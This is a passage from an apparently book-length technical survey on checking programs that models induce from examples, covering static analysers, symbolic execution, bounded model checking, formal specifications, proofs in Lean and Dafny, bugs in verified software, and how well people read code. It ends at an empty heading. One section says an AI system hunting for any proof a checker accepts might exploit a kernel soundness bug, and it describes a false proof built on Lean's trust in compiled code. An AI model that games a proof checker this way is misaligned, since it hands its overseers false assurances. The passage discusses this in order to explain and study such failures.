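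All three warnings are correct, as the inputs [-1], [1] and [604118273950] confirm. But the same analysis would raise a false alarm about a program that returns 0 only when the first element is 0.

Whether a warning is a false alarm can also depend on which inputs are allowed. A and B crash on an empty list, and their code does not show whether they will ever receive one. An analyser given only the length range [0,∞) will warn about both. These warnings are correct if a row can be empty. If every row contains at least one figure, they are false alarms, and the tester can remove them by setting the range to [1,∞).

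*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a security scanner's warnings led language models to remove a setting their programs needed. The BaxBench benchmark requires model-written web servers to accept connections on all of a machine's network addresses so that the tests can reach them. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, flags this setting as a risk. When the researchers passed Semgrep's warnings to the models, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to prioritize the task.

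Semgrep and Bandit look for code patterns associated with known weaknesses. They are not sound, so they can miss problems, and they can also raise false alarms. Lunghi and colleagues compared the tools' warnings with separate security checks on working Python programs from three language models. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) had reviewers inspect 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one weakness. The study compared the reviewers' results with those of Semgrep and of CodeQL, a tool that can also trace data through a program.

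| Programs and tool | Insecure programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that were insecure | Share of all programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus tasks, Semgrep and Bandit | 4–6% | 75–83% | 62–87% |
| RiskyPy tasks, Semgrep and Bandit | 80–94% | 48–61% | 46–58% |
| GPT-4o programs, CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 39% |
| GPT-4o programs, Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 39% |

The scanners found most of the insecure RiskyPy programs, but that benchmark contains only tasks whose solutions tend to trigger warnings. The scanners also flagged so many secure programs that a warning was hardly any evidence that a program was insecure. The RiskyPy figures are also uncertain, because a language model judged which programs were secure, and two experts agreed with each other on only 66 per cent of a sample.

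Semgrep rated 60 per cent of the GPT-4o programs as secure and the reviewers rated 61 per cent as secure, but the figures were close only because Semgrep's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. An earlier comparison, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), found that three scanners each missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of 44 samples.

These rates apply to tools that look for known security weaknesses, not to sound analyses of small functions. Program B contains no such weakness, so a scanner would have nothing to flag, even if the demonstrator wanted the largest number.

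### Using a solver to compare two programs

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for any value. Suppose the input is a list [a,b]. Program A sets `best` to a and then tests whether b is greater than a, so there are two paths through the code. Each path has a path condition, a formula that describes the inputs that follow it. Program B has no test and always returns a.

| Path condition | Output of A | Output of B |
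|---|---|---|
| b > a | b | a |
| b ≤ a | a | a |

An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, and can often prove that none exist. To check whether A and B differ on the first path, the tester gives the solver the formula "b > a and b ≠ a". The solver might return a = 0 and b = 1. On the resulting list, [0,1], A returns 1 and B returns 0. For the second path, the formula is "b ≤ a and a ≠ a", which has no solution.

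A and B therefore differ on a two-element list exactly when its second number is larger. Running both programs on many inputs can also find [0,1], but it cannot prove that they agree on every two-element list whose second number is not larger. The solver can also find E's fault easily, because the path condition for the faulty branch contains the number that triggers it.

*Deconstructing Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (Ball and Daniel, 2016) describes a version for Python that begins with an ordinary run. One example function finds the largest of four numbers a, b, c and d using three comparisons. With four zeros as input, the tests a < b, c < d and a < c all fail. The solver then looks for an input on which the first test succeeds, such as (0,2,0,0), one on which the first fails but the second succeeds, and one on which only the third succeeds. Each new input makes the program take a new path,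 and the process repeats. Because this function has no loop, the tool eventually runs out of paths.

A loop can produce a very large number of paths. In program A, each element after the first may or may not be a new largest number, so a list of n elements has 2^(n−1) possible paths. That is 512 for ten elements and more than 500 million for thirty.

CrossHair uses a solver to look for differences between two Python functions. CrossHair's *The Details* gives the example of two seemingly equivalent functions that remove the element at position i from a list. CrossHair found that they differ for the list [9,0] and position -1, which in Python means the last element. One leaves the list unchanged and the other turns it into [9,9,0]. According to the documentation, finding no difference does not guarantee equivalence, and CrossHair will probably miss differences in complex code.

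Symbolic execution can also help with voting among model-written programs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution to group programs that behave alike, instead of comparing their outputs on sampled inputs. The comparison only covers executions up to a limit.

### Checking loops up to a bound

Bounded model checking replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, translates the result into a formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the property. With four copies of A's loop body, the formula covers all lists of one to five elements, whatever numbers they contain. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the property holds for all those lists.

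The result does not apply to longer lists. With a limit of three elements, the checker proves that A is equivalent to a program that returns the largest of the first three elements. With a limit of four, it finds a list on which they differ, such as [0,0,0,1]. Covering every length usually requires a person or a model to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass of the loop.

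In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) tried this method on 8,918 C++ programs for programming-contest problems, 7,223 written by three open-weight language models and the rest by people. They used ESBMC, a bounded model checker. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) covers the tool's history since 2009.

At first, ESBMC could not read 5,039 of the programs, mostly because of one line that loads the standard library. After the researchers made three edits that did not change the programs' behaviour, ESBMC reached a verdict on 39.9 per cent of them and ran out of time on 3,036 others.

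ESBMC reported failures in 60 per cent of the human-written programs on which it reached a verdict, although the contests had accepted all of them as correct. Many of its warnings concerned inputs that the contest problems exclude. For one program, the failing input was a count of -2,147,483,648.

ESBMC also passed 99 programs that failed when the researchers ran them with error detection switched on. In one, a counter overflowed after more than two billion loop iterations. ESBMC had examined only the first ten, and the researchers had switched off its check for whether a loop could run longer than that.

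A violation that a checker reports may also lie in its model of the surrounding software. ESBMC replaces the C++ standard library with its own simplified version. In *Decalage* (2026), researchers ran ESBMC on code from four small language models. Of the 123 violations in the first round, 96 (78 per cent) were in the simplified library, so the researchers did not count them as defects in the generated code.

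### Database queries

Solvers have done much better on SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Benchmarks for systems that turn questions into SQL usually run the system's query and a human-written reference query on one test database, and accept the system's query if the results match. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to search for another database on which the two queries return different results.

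Suppose one query selects all customer numbers greater than 1 and the other selects those greater than 2. On a database with a single row whose customer number is x, the queries return different results if x > 1 and x ≤ 2. The solver returns x = 2, which gives a one-row database on which the queries differ.

The researchers examined queries from ten systems on the 1,533 questions of the BIRD benchmark, allowing up to five rows per table. Their tool could translate 94 to 97 per cent of the query pairs that had passed the original test. When it found a database on which the two queries gave different results, the search took less than four seconds on average. The systems' accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, and the highest-ranked system dropped to fourth place. In a separate test of that system, the tool found few additional differences when the limit was raised beyond three rows.

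The tool supported fewer queries on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark. It supported 61 per cent of one system's queries and 51 per cent of GPT-5's. About half of the unsupported queries used window functions, an SQL feature the solver could not handle.

A separating database proves that two queries differ but does not show which one is right. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the differences by hand. The system's query was wrong in 26 per cent of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10 per cent, and the human-written reference query was wrong in most of the others.

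### Languages that allow a definite answer

Rice's theorem applies to languages in which people can write any program. If a language is restricted enough, a tool can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. *Algorithmic Verification of Single-Pass List Processing Programs* (Alur and Černý, 2010) defines such a language. Its programs read a list once from left to right and keep a fixed number of variables. They can compare list elements but not do arithmetic with them, and every number they output must come from the input.

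Programs A and B meet these conditions. The restriction helps because, for any list given to both programs, a checker only needs to track whether the largest number so far, which A stores, still equals the first element, which B will return. The two are equal at the start. Once a larger number appears, they differ, and no later element can make them equal again. The checker therefore has only two cases to consider, however long the list is, and the programs return different results in the second.

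A version of A that uses `>=` instead of `>` always stores the same number as A. The checker would find no situation in which the two differ, proving them equivalent on lists of every length. Alur and Černý proved that a checker can always decide whether two programs in their language are equivalent, and whether a program meets a specification written in a similar form. The memory required grows polynomially with the size of the programs, but the running time may grow much faster.

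To provide these guarantees, the language excludes many useful programs. C fits only if 0 counts as an extra input, because 0 may not be in the list. A program that adds up a list does not fit at all, and neither does one that checks for repeated numbers, since it would have to remember every number it has seen. Alur and Černý found that several ways of extending the language make even basic questions undecidable.

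*BEK* takes a similar approach to text. It describes a language for writing functions that make text safe to display on a web page. A compiler turns each program into a symbolic finite transducer, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads text one character at a time. Each transition between states applies only to characters that meet a condition, such as "any capital letter". Algorithms can then check whether applying a function twice has the same effect as applying it once, among other properties. The time this check takes grows with the square of the number of states.

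The rule that turns January into jan would fit this kind of machine, because it only needs to count up to three characters and write each in lower case. For English letters, it gives the same result as a rule that lowercases the whole word and then takes three characters. The two rules differ on İzmir, because Python lowercases the Turkish capital İ to two characters. Taking three characters first gives a result of four characters, while lowercasing first gives three.

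ARC grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, which allows another way to get a complete answer. If a program's loops only go through rows or columns, 30 copies of each loop's body cover every allowed grid. For a given grid size, each output cell then becomes a fixed formula over the input cells. A solver may be able to compare these formulas directly, without trying all 10^900 grids of the largest size.

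The 47-byte and 152-byte programs for moving a cyan shape agree on every grid the code-golf contest's generator produces, so tests from that generator could not settle whether the programs are equivalent. A solver that may choose any grid could show that they differ by putting a cyan cell in the bottom row. If the tester allows only the kind of grid the generator produces, the solver could instead prove that the programs are equivalent on those grids.

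A restricted language also contains fewer wrong programs that fit the demonstrations, but it may be unable to express the rule the demonstrator had in mind. This limit is one reason synthesizers often use Python even though it is hard to analyse. Ball and Daniel point out that a Python method call can run different code depending on class relationships that change during execution. Even simple arithmetic can be too hard to analyse. One of their functions takes three positive whole numbers, x, y and z, and returns a message if x³ + y³ = z³. Proving that it never returns the message means proving Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes.

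Ball and Daniel describe replacing such expressions with values from an actual run, which lets the analysis continue but means it no longer covers every input. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) instead has a language model write simplified substitutes for the difficult parts. In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025), language models wrote rules for checking text in both Python and a solver's own language. The researchers could prove some of the solver-language rules equivalent to reference versions, but they knew of no method for doing this with Python functions.

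The fault in program E would be much harder to confirm if the program compared a cryptographic hash of the first number with a stored value, instead of comparing the number itself with 604118273950. To find an input that triggers the fault, a solver would have to reverse the hash, and cryptographic hashes are designed to make that infeasible. The analysis that tracks copies of list elements would still warn about `return 0`, but the tester might never find out whether any list makes the program reach that line.

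## Proving a program against a written specification

To prove that program A is right on lists of every length, someone has to supply a loop invariant and a specification of what "right" means, because the code contains neither.

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true of the input, and the postcondition is what must be true of the output. Formal verification proves that, for every input that meets the precondition, the program stops and its output meets the postcondition. The approach goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper.

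### A proof of A and a proof of B

For program A, let the precondition be that the list has at least one element. Let the postcondition be that the output is in the list and no element is greater than the output.

The loop is the difficult part because it can run any number of times. The proof uses the invariant that `best` is an element of the list and that no element read so far exceeds `best`.

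1. Before the loop, A sets `best` to the first element, which exists because of the precondition. It is the only element read so far, and it does not exceed itself.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and A reads the next element, x. If x is greater than `best`, A copies x into `best`. The new value is in the list, and no earlier element exceeds it, because none exceeded the old, smaller value. If x is not greater, `best` stays as it was and x does not exceed it. The invariant holds in both cases.
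3. The loop stops because the list is finite. By then A has read every element, so no element of the list exceeds `best`, which is what the postcondition requires.

This argument does not depend on the length of the list. For program C, the same argument fails at the first step, because C starts with 0, which may not be in the list. The list [-1] shows that C is wrong. A failed proof alone would not show this, because another invariant might have worked.

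In Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes the specification and the invariant next to the code:

```dafny
method A(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best in xs
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= best
{
  best := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> xs[k] <= best
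  {
    if xs[i] > best { best := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. Dafny turns the three steps of the proof into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver.

Lean, another language for programs and proofs, relies less on a solver. A person or an AI system writes the proof in steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that such a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, so nobody has to trust whatever wrote the proof. De Moura adds that proofs which depend on a solver often break when the solver changes.

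Program B has the same precondition, and its postcondition is that the output is the first element. B's only line returns that element, so there is nothing more to prove.

Both proofs are valid, and both programs fit the three demonstrations. If we swap the postconditions, both proofs fail, because A and B differ on [0,1]. We could even prove C and D correct against some specification, because every program meets the specification that describes what it does. A proof of B therefore establishes what B does on all inputs, but we still have to guess what the demonstrator intended when we choose the postcondition.

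### Where a specification could come from

The demonstrations are themselves a specification. For example, one requires the output for [3,1,2] to be 3. All four programs meet this specification, so distinguishing between them requires information beyond the demonstrations.

The demonstrator is the best source of a specification, but people often give examples because a formal description is harder to write than the program. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving the fast one equivalent to it. For A, the slow program could sort the list and take the last element. The demonstrator would still have to confirm that this is the intended rule.

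People can specify general safety limits without knowing the rule. For example, a program should always stop, should not delete files, and should not return an ARC grid with more than 30 rows. These limits are worth proving, but they don't determine the rule. A, B, C and D, for instance, all stop on every non-empty list of whole numbers and return a whole number.

Some requirements follow from the kind of task. For example, decompressing a compressed file should return the original data. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude, with minimal human guidance, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that the Lean version meets this requirement for all data smaller than one gigabyte. A pair of functions that leave the data unchanged would also meet it, so the library's existing tests, which the Lean version also passed, still matter.

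A language model could also write the specification. In Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026), agents studied three existing codebases, wrote specifications for them, proved more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. A codebase usually has names, comments and documentation that suggest what the code is for. But given only three demonstrations, the model has to guess whether people would more often mean "the largest" or "the first". If it also wrote the program, it may make the same wrong guess in both.

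### How often specifications are wrong

A specification can be too strict and reject a correct output, or too weak and accept a wrong one. *SpecRL* (2026) gives the example of a method called Max whose specification requires only that the result be at least 0. This specification is too weak because it accepts 7 as the largest element of [1,2], and too strict because it rejects -1 for [-2,-1]. Program C provably meets it and program A does not.

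Researchers usually test for the two faults separately. They first check that the specification accepts outputs known to be correct, then that it rejects wrong ones. The wrong outputs often come from mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small bug added deliberately. Both checks are necessary. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a postcondition that is always true gets a perfect score on the first check. A specification that passes both may still miss bugs that the mutants did not contain.

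Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, asked models to write postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from real projects. In a single attempt, 48 per cent of GPT-5's sets of postconditions accepted every correct run, but only 26 per cent also rejected every mutant. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 63 and 21 per cent. In a sample of 50 mutants that the postconditions failed to reject, 78 per cent were missed because the constraints on the return value were too weak, with some checking only its type or a rough range.

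Specifications written from a description in words have similar faults. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had two small models write specifications for two sets of programming tasks. Between 18 and 42 per cent of the specifications passed both checks on the easier set, and between 9 and 28 per cent on the harder one. One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return -1 if there is none. The most common specification allowed -1 for every list, so it would accept a faulty program that returns -1 for [6,0,1,2,3], where the right answer is 1.

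To filter out such errors, the researchers had the model write each specification in two artificial languages with different structures, and kept it only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. On the harder tasks, between 50 and 64 per cent of the specifications they kept passed both checks, but the method produced an accepted specification for only 9 per cent of those tasks.

Larger models do much better when the description is clear. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents write specifications for the 161 problems of CLEVER, a benchmark in Lean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 91 per cent of them with a simple prompt and 98 per cent with more guidance. Defensibility is a looser standard than a test with mutants, since the agents judged the specifications and the researchers inspected those judgements.

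The same audit found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 21 of them, the author had misinterpreted the problem's description, and in 15 the author had written "and" where the specification needed "if … then". In the specification for A, the second mistake would turn "if k is a position in the list, element k does not exceed the output" into "k is a position in the list and element k does not exceed the output". No program can make that true for every number k, because a list of three elements has no position 100.

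Other mistakes made the specification too weak, so a proof could succeed. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, and GPT-5.4 against 33. These proofs are as valid as the proof of B, and a user who saw only that verification had succeeded would have had no reason to doubt the programs.

Some descriptions also have more than one sound reading, and only the person who set the task can choose between them. For 13 further problems, the agents' specifications and the reference were both defensible but not equivalent, and they differed most often on edge cases. Dai and Liu's team found a similar ambiguity in the task of checking whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in another word. The description does not cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty. In one artificial language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" in that case,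 and in the other, all ten required "true".

### Proofs have become cheap

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (an extension of the language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications badly translated from another language.

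Success rates on several other benchmarks have since risen sharply. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean. CLEVER (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, requires a model to match a hidden reference specification and then prove a program against it. VeruSAGE-Bench contains 849 proof tasks from Rust systems software, and VeriContest contains about a thousand problems from programming contests. The later results in the table come from Sosso's team; *P³* (2026), whose method plans a program and its proof together; *SeVerus* (2026); and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

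| Benchmark | Best result in the original study | Later result | Source of later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 20.1% of proofs | 74.6% of programs with proofs | *P³* |
| CLEVER | 1 of 161 problems | 59 of 161 problems | Sosso and colleagues |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | over 80% of proofs | 93.9% of proofs | *SeVerus* |
| VeriContest | 14% of proofs | 100% of proofs | Serbanuta and colleagues |

Better models are only part of the reason. The original VeriContest figure is for a single attempt at proofs in Verus, while the later system wrote its proofs in Lean and could run a proof checker and correct its mistakes. The original VERINA figure already allows for 64 rounds of correction, and the best single-attempt result was 11.2 per cent. The CLEVER figure understates what the agents could do, because it requires a match with reference specifications that are often wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote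 and proved programs for 151 of the 157 solvable problems when working from its own defensible specifications.

One VeriContest problem is to reverse the digits of a whole number. The program keeps two numbers, the digits still to be read and the digits reversed so far. For 123, they start as 123 and 0 and become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. The key part of the invariant is that continuing from the current pair always leads to the expected answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof and completed about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes.

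The median proof across all 1,325 VeriContest theorems took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proved each of the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest. Much longer proofs are now possible. According to a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean.

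### What is still hard

Large programs remain difficult to verify because their proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent implemented and proved everything in 27 of the repositories, but proved no specifications in the hardest ones. Agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of building a library of shared intermediate results. They sometimes made a proof easier by writing a simpler program, but on the harder repositories their rewrites broke proofs elsewhere.

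Vero also lets agents prove that no program can meet a given specification, or that the reference code is wrong. During the benchmark's construction, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method works for contradictory specifications, such as the one with the misplaced "and", but not for weak specifications, which are easier to satisfy than intended.

Induced programs are usually small, so the difficulties with large repositories seldom arise. If a contest problem costs about a dollar to prove, A and B should cost less, and choosing the specification becomes the main task. The original VeriContest results support this. On its first attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92 per cent of the problems but a correct specification for only 48 per cent, so even with a perfect prover it would have completed fewer than half of the problems from the description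 alone.

### What verified software still got wrong

Users have found bugs in software that came with a proof. The fault can lie in the specification, in unverified parts of the program's environment, such as the system that runs it, or in the checker that accepted the proof. When agents proved programs against CLEVER's flawed references, the fault was in the specification.

In several well-known cases, bugs in verified software came from what surrounded the verified code. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, which turn C code into machine instructions, by giving them random programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes recounts that the team found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but some in its unverified front end. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues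 studied three verified distributed systems, which run across several machines, and found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

In April 2026, kirancodes repeated this kind of test on the Lean version of zlib. A Claude agent fuzzed it for about 19 hours without being told that the code had been verified. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside that code.

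The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was close to the largest number the machine could represent, the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the program then read far more data than the reserved space could hold. The second bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. Both bugs were in unverified code surrounding the verified code, although kirancodes also describes the second as a missing specification.

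A proof can also depend on a translation between languages. Serbanuta and colleagues proved theorems about Lean translations of Rust programs, so their results apply to the original programs only if the translations behave the same way. They ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences, but tests can't rule out differences on untested inputs.

Checker failures are rarer, but they can make any theorem appear true. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check one part of a definition. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it too. The developers,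 quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attribute this to unrelated bugs in the two checkers. They submitted a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving a report.

Only code that sent a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug, so an ordinary proof was unlikely to do so by accident. An AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept might still find a way to trigger it. According to a security notice from Openwall (2026), de Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening." A few days earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

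In September, Trail of Bits produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without exploiting any fault in Lean's kernel. A user can tell Lean to accept the result of running compiled code as a step in a proof. For a request to extract text from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The two results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean lists this reliance on compiled code among a proof's assumptions, and Serbanuta's team rejected every proof that used it.

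## Reading the program to predict what it will do

Before anyone can rely on a proof, somebody has to read the specification and decide whether it is the right one. For programs as short as A to E, that person could read the program instead, which requires no input generator, property or solver. But readers make mistakes, and researchers have measured how often.

### What a reader can notice

A test shows what D returns for one list, but someone reading the code can quickly see that D only looks up the demonstrations. Other shortcuts are visible in the code in similar ways.

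| Program | What a reader can see | Input that confirms it | Why tests may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | It starts from 0, which may not be in the list | [-1] | The generator produces no negative numbers |
| D | Its table contains only the demonstrations | [2,9] | The tester reuses the demonstrations |
| E | It treats one 12-digit number differently | [604118273950] | Random lists almost never start with that number |
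| A phone-number program that requires the area code 865 | The 865 comes from the user's rows | 425-706-7709 | Every row in the spreadsheet has the same area code |
| A border-drawing program that loops over 15 rows | The 15 is the height of the example grids | A grid with 16 rows | The generator produces only 15-by-15 grids |

Each suspicion leads to an input that someone can run, so it is cheap to check.

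D's table is easy to spot because its entries look like the demonstrations. Nobody can decode a large integer or a block of compressed text by eye, but its presence is still a warning, because a program that finds the largest number doesn't need one. Another sign is that the program gets longer with every new demonstration.

A reader can also object to a rule whose outputs are all correct. The 47-byte program from the code-golf contest computes a colour change as a remainder after division by 3, and hardly anyone would think of the change that way. The reader can see from the code that the program would turn green, colour number 3, into black.

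### Rules that models state in words

A system that predicts an output directly can also state a rule, and people can read that rule as they would read code. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, collected such rules for ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-format puzzles that each involve a simple concept, such as inside and outside. They asked three models for an output grid and a rule, then judged by hand whether the rule captured the intended concept, fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, or failed to fit them. They compared the models with people who had solved the same puzzles in an earlier study.

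| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models received the grids as numbers and could use Python, while the people saw pictures. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the people's rules for correct grids, so the human share of unintended rules may be higher than 7 per cent. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

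One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the solver must return the middle one. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by their code numbers and take the second. It fitted the demonstrations and gave the correct answer. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box instead of the shape at the bottom of the stack. That rule would have worked on all the puzzle's test inputs, so only someone who read it could have found the problem. For a third puzzle, o3 gave a separate case for each demonstration, much as program D does.

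Some of the unintended rules produced wrong grids. When the task was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed removing the two smallest, using colour numbers to break ties. Someone who knew the intended rule could have predicted the failure without seeing the grid.

The rule a model states may not be what produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the models' own grids in 92 to 98 per cent of the cases they could assess. This makes the rules useful evidence, but a match shows only that the rule describes that grid. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test cases, its rule stayed in the same category in only about 55 per cent of the cases they could compare.

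An executed program has no such gap, because the interpreter computes the output from the text that the reader sees. Comments and function names, which are also rules stated in words, may not match what the program does. If someone labelled program B "returns the largest number", it would still return the first number.

### How well people predict outputs

Researchers usually measure whether people understand code by giving them a program and an input and asking for the exact output. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2013), people with at least some Python experience predicted the output of ten short programs. Their answers were exactly right in 1,007 of 1,602 trials, or 63 per cent.

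Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, used harder functions, each with fewer than 15 lines of Python or JavaScript. Fifty computer science students made 600 predictions using only pencil and paper. They were right 40 per cent of the time on the plain versions, 38 per cent when the names were misleading, 34 per cent when the researchers had rearranged the order of execution, and 31 per cent when new names were combined with rearranged code. With only about 120 answers per version, even the largest of these differences could be due to chance. The low score on plain code is harder to dismiss, although some of the students had never used the language and professional programmers might do better.

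One function computed a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. Of the twelve students who saw the code in its original order, only one correctly gave the fourteenth term as 927. Many of the others guessed small numbers such as 12 or 15. Predicting outputs is harder than checking an induced program in one respect, because a student could understand the rule perfectly and still add wrongly, while a checker can leave the sum to a computer. But it is easier in another, because the researchers supplied the input, and someone checking program C has to think of trying a list of negative numbers.

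Researchers call the smallest code patterns that reliably mislead programmers "atoms of confusion". Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, tested 14 of them on 132 students. For seven of the patterns, the students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake than with equivalent code without the pattern. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), earlier researchers found one such pattern every 23 lines on average. The 47-byte program contains something similar, a call to `g.pop()` that returns the bottom row of the grid but also deletes it, so `g` has one fewer row when the program uses it again a few characters later.

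Familiar code causes a different kind of mistake. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) reports that people make many more errors when a standard loop starts or ends in an unusual place, because they expect it to do the usual thing. In C, a reader who recognises "keep the largest number so far" may not ask why `best` starts at 0. The same review describes an experiment in which misleading names were worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet, so a reader who distrusts a program's names could replace them with letters before reading it.

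### Noticing that something is wrong

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali, Brun and Endres, 2026) tested fault-finding more directly than the experiments on predicting outputs, in which participants were not asked to find a fault. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a model-written assertion about its output, and asked whether the assertion was correct.

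One example of the difficulty is a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion that checks its output should compare numbers in different positions, but it compares only numbers with different values, so it would reject the correct answer for [2,2], where the two numbers are equal.

The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Since half of the assertions were wrong, only about three in five of the ones they approved were right. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Poor explanations led to lower accuracy than good ones, but raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to write a specification and a person to approve it, because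 approving it requires the same kind of judgement.

An AI reviewer can also narrow what people look at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to errors in logic. Developers who started from a review by ChatGPT kept 89 per cent of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found a larger number of minor problems than developers working alone, but not of serious ones. Even developers given a review that listed every planted problem saved no time, because they still had to check each point against the code.

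Seeing a simple rule can make people less likely to notice an unusual input. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. All participants received the same predictions, but only some could see the formula. The simplest version of the formula used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

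As expected, people who saw this simple formula were best at predicting the model's output. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote their own estimates before seeing the model. It reappeared in the fourth but essentially vanished when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

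The participants were members of the public and the formula was not a program, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the researchers could see that the same formula overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the misleading apartment. A visible rule helps someone look for inputs on which it fails. Before reading a program for the shopkeeper, a checker could therefore write down some unusual lists, such as one with only losses, and then work through the code on each one.

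### Language models as readers

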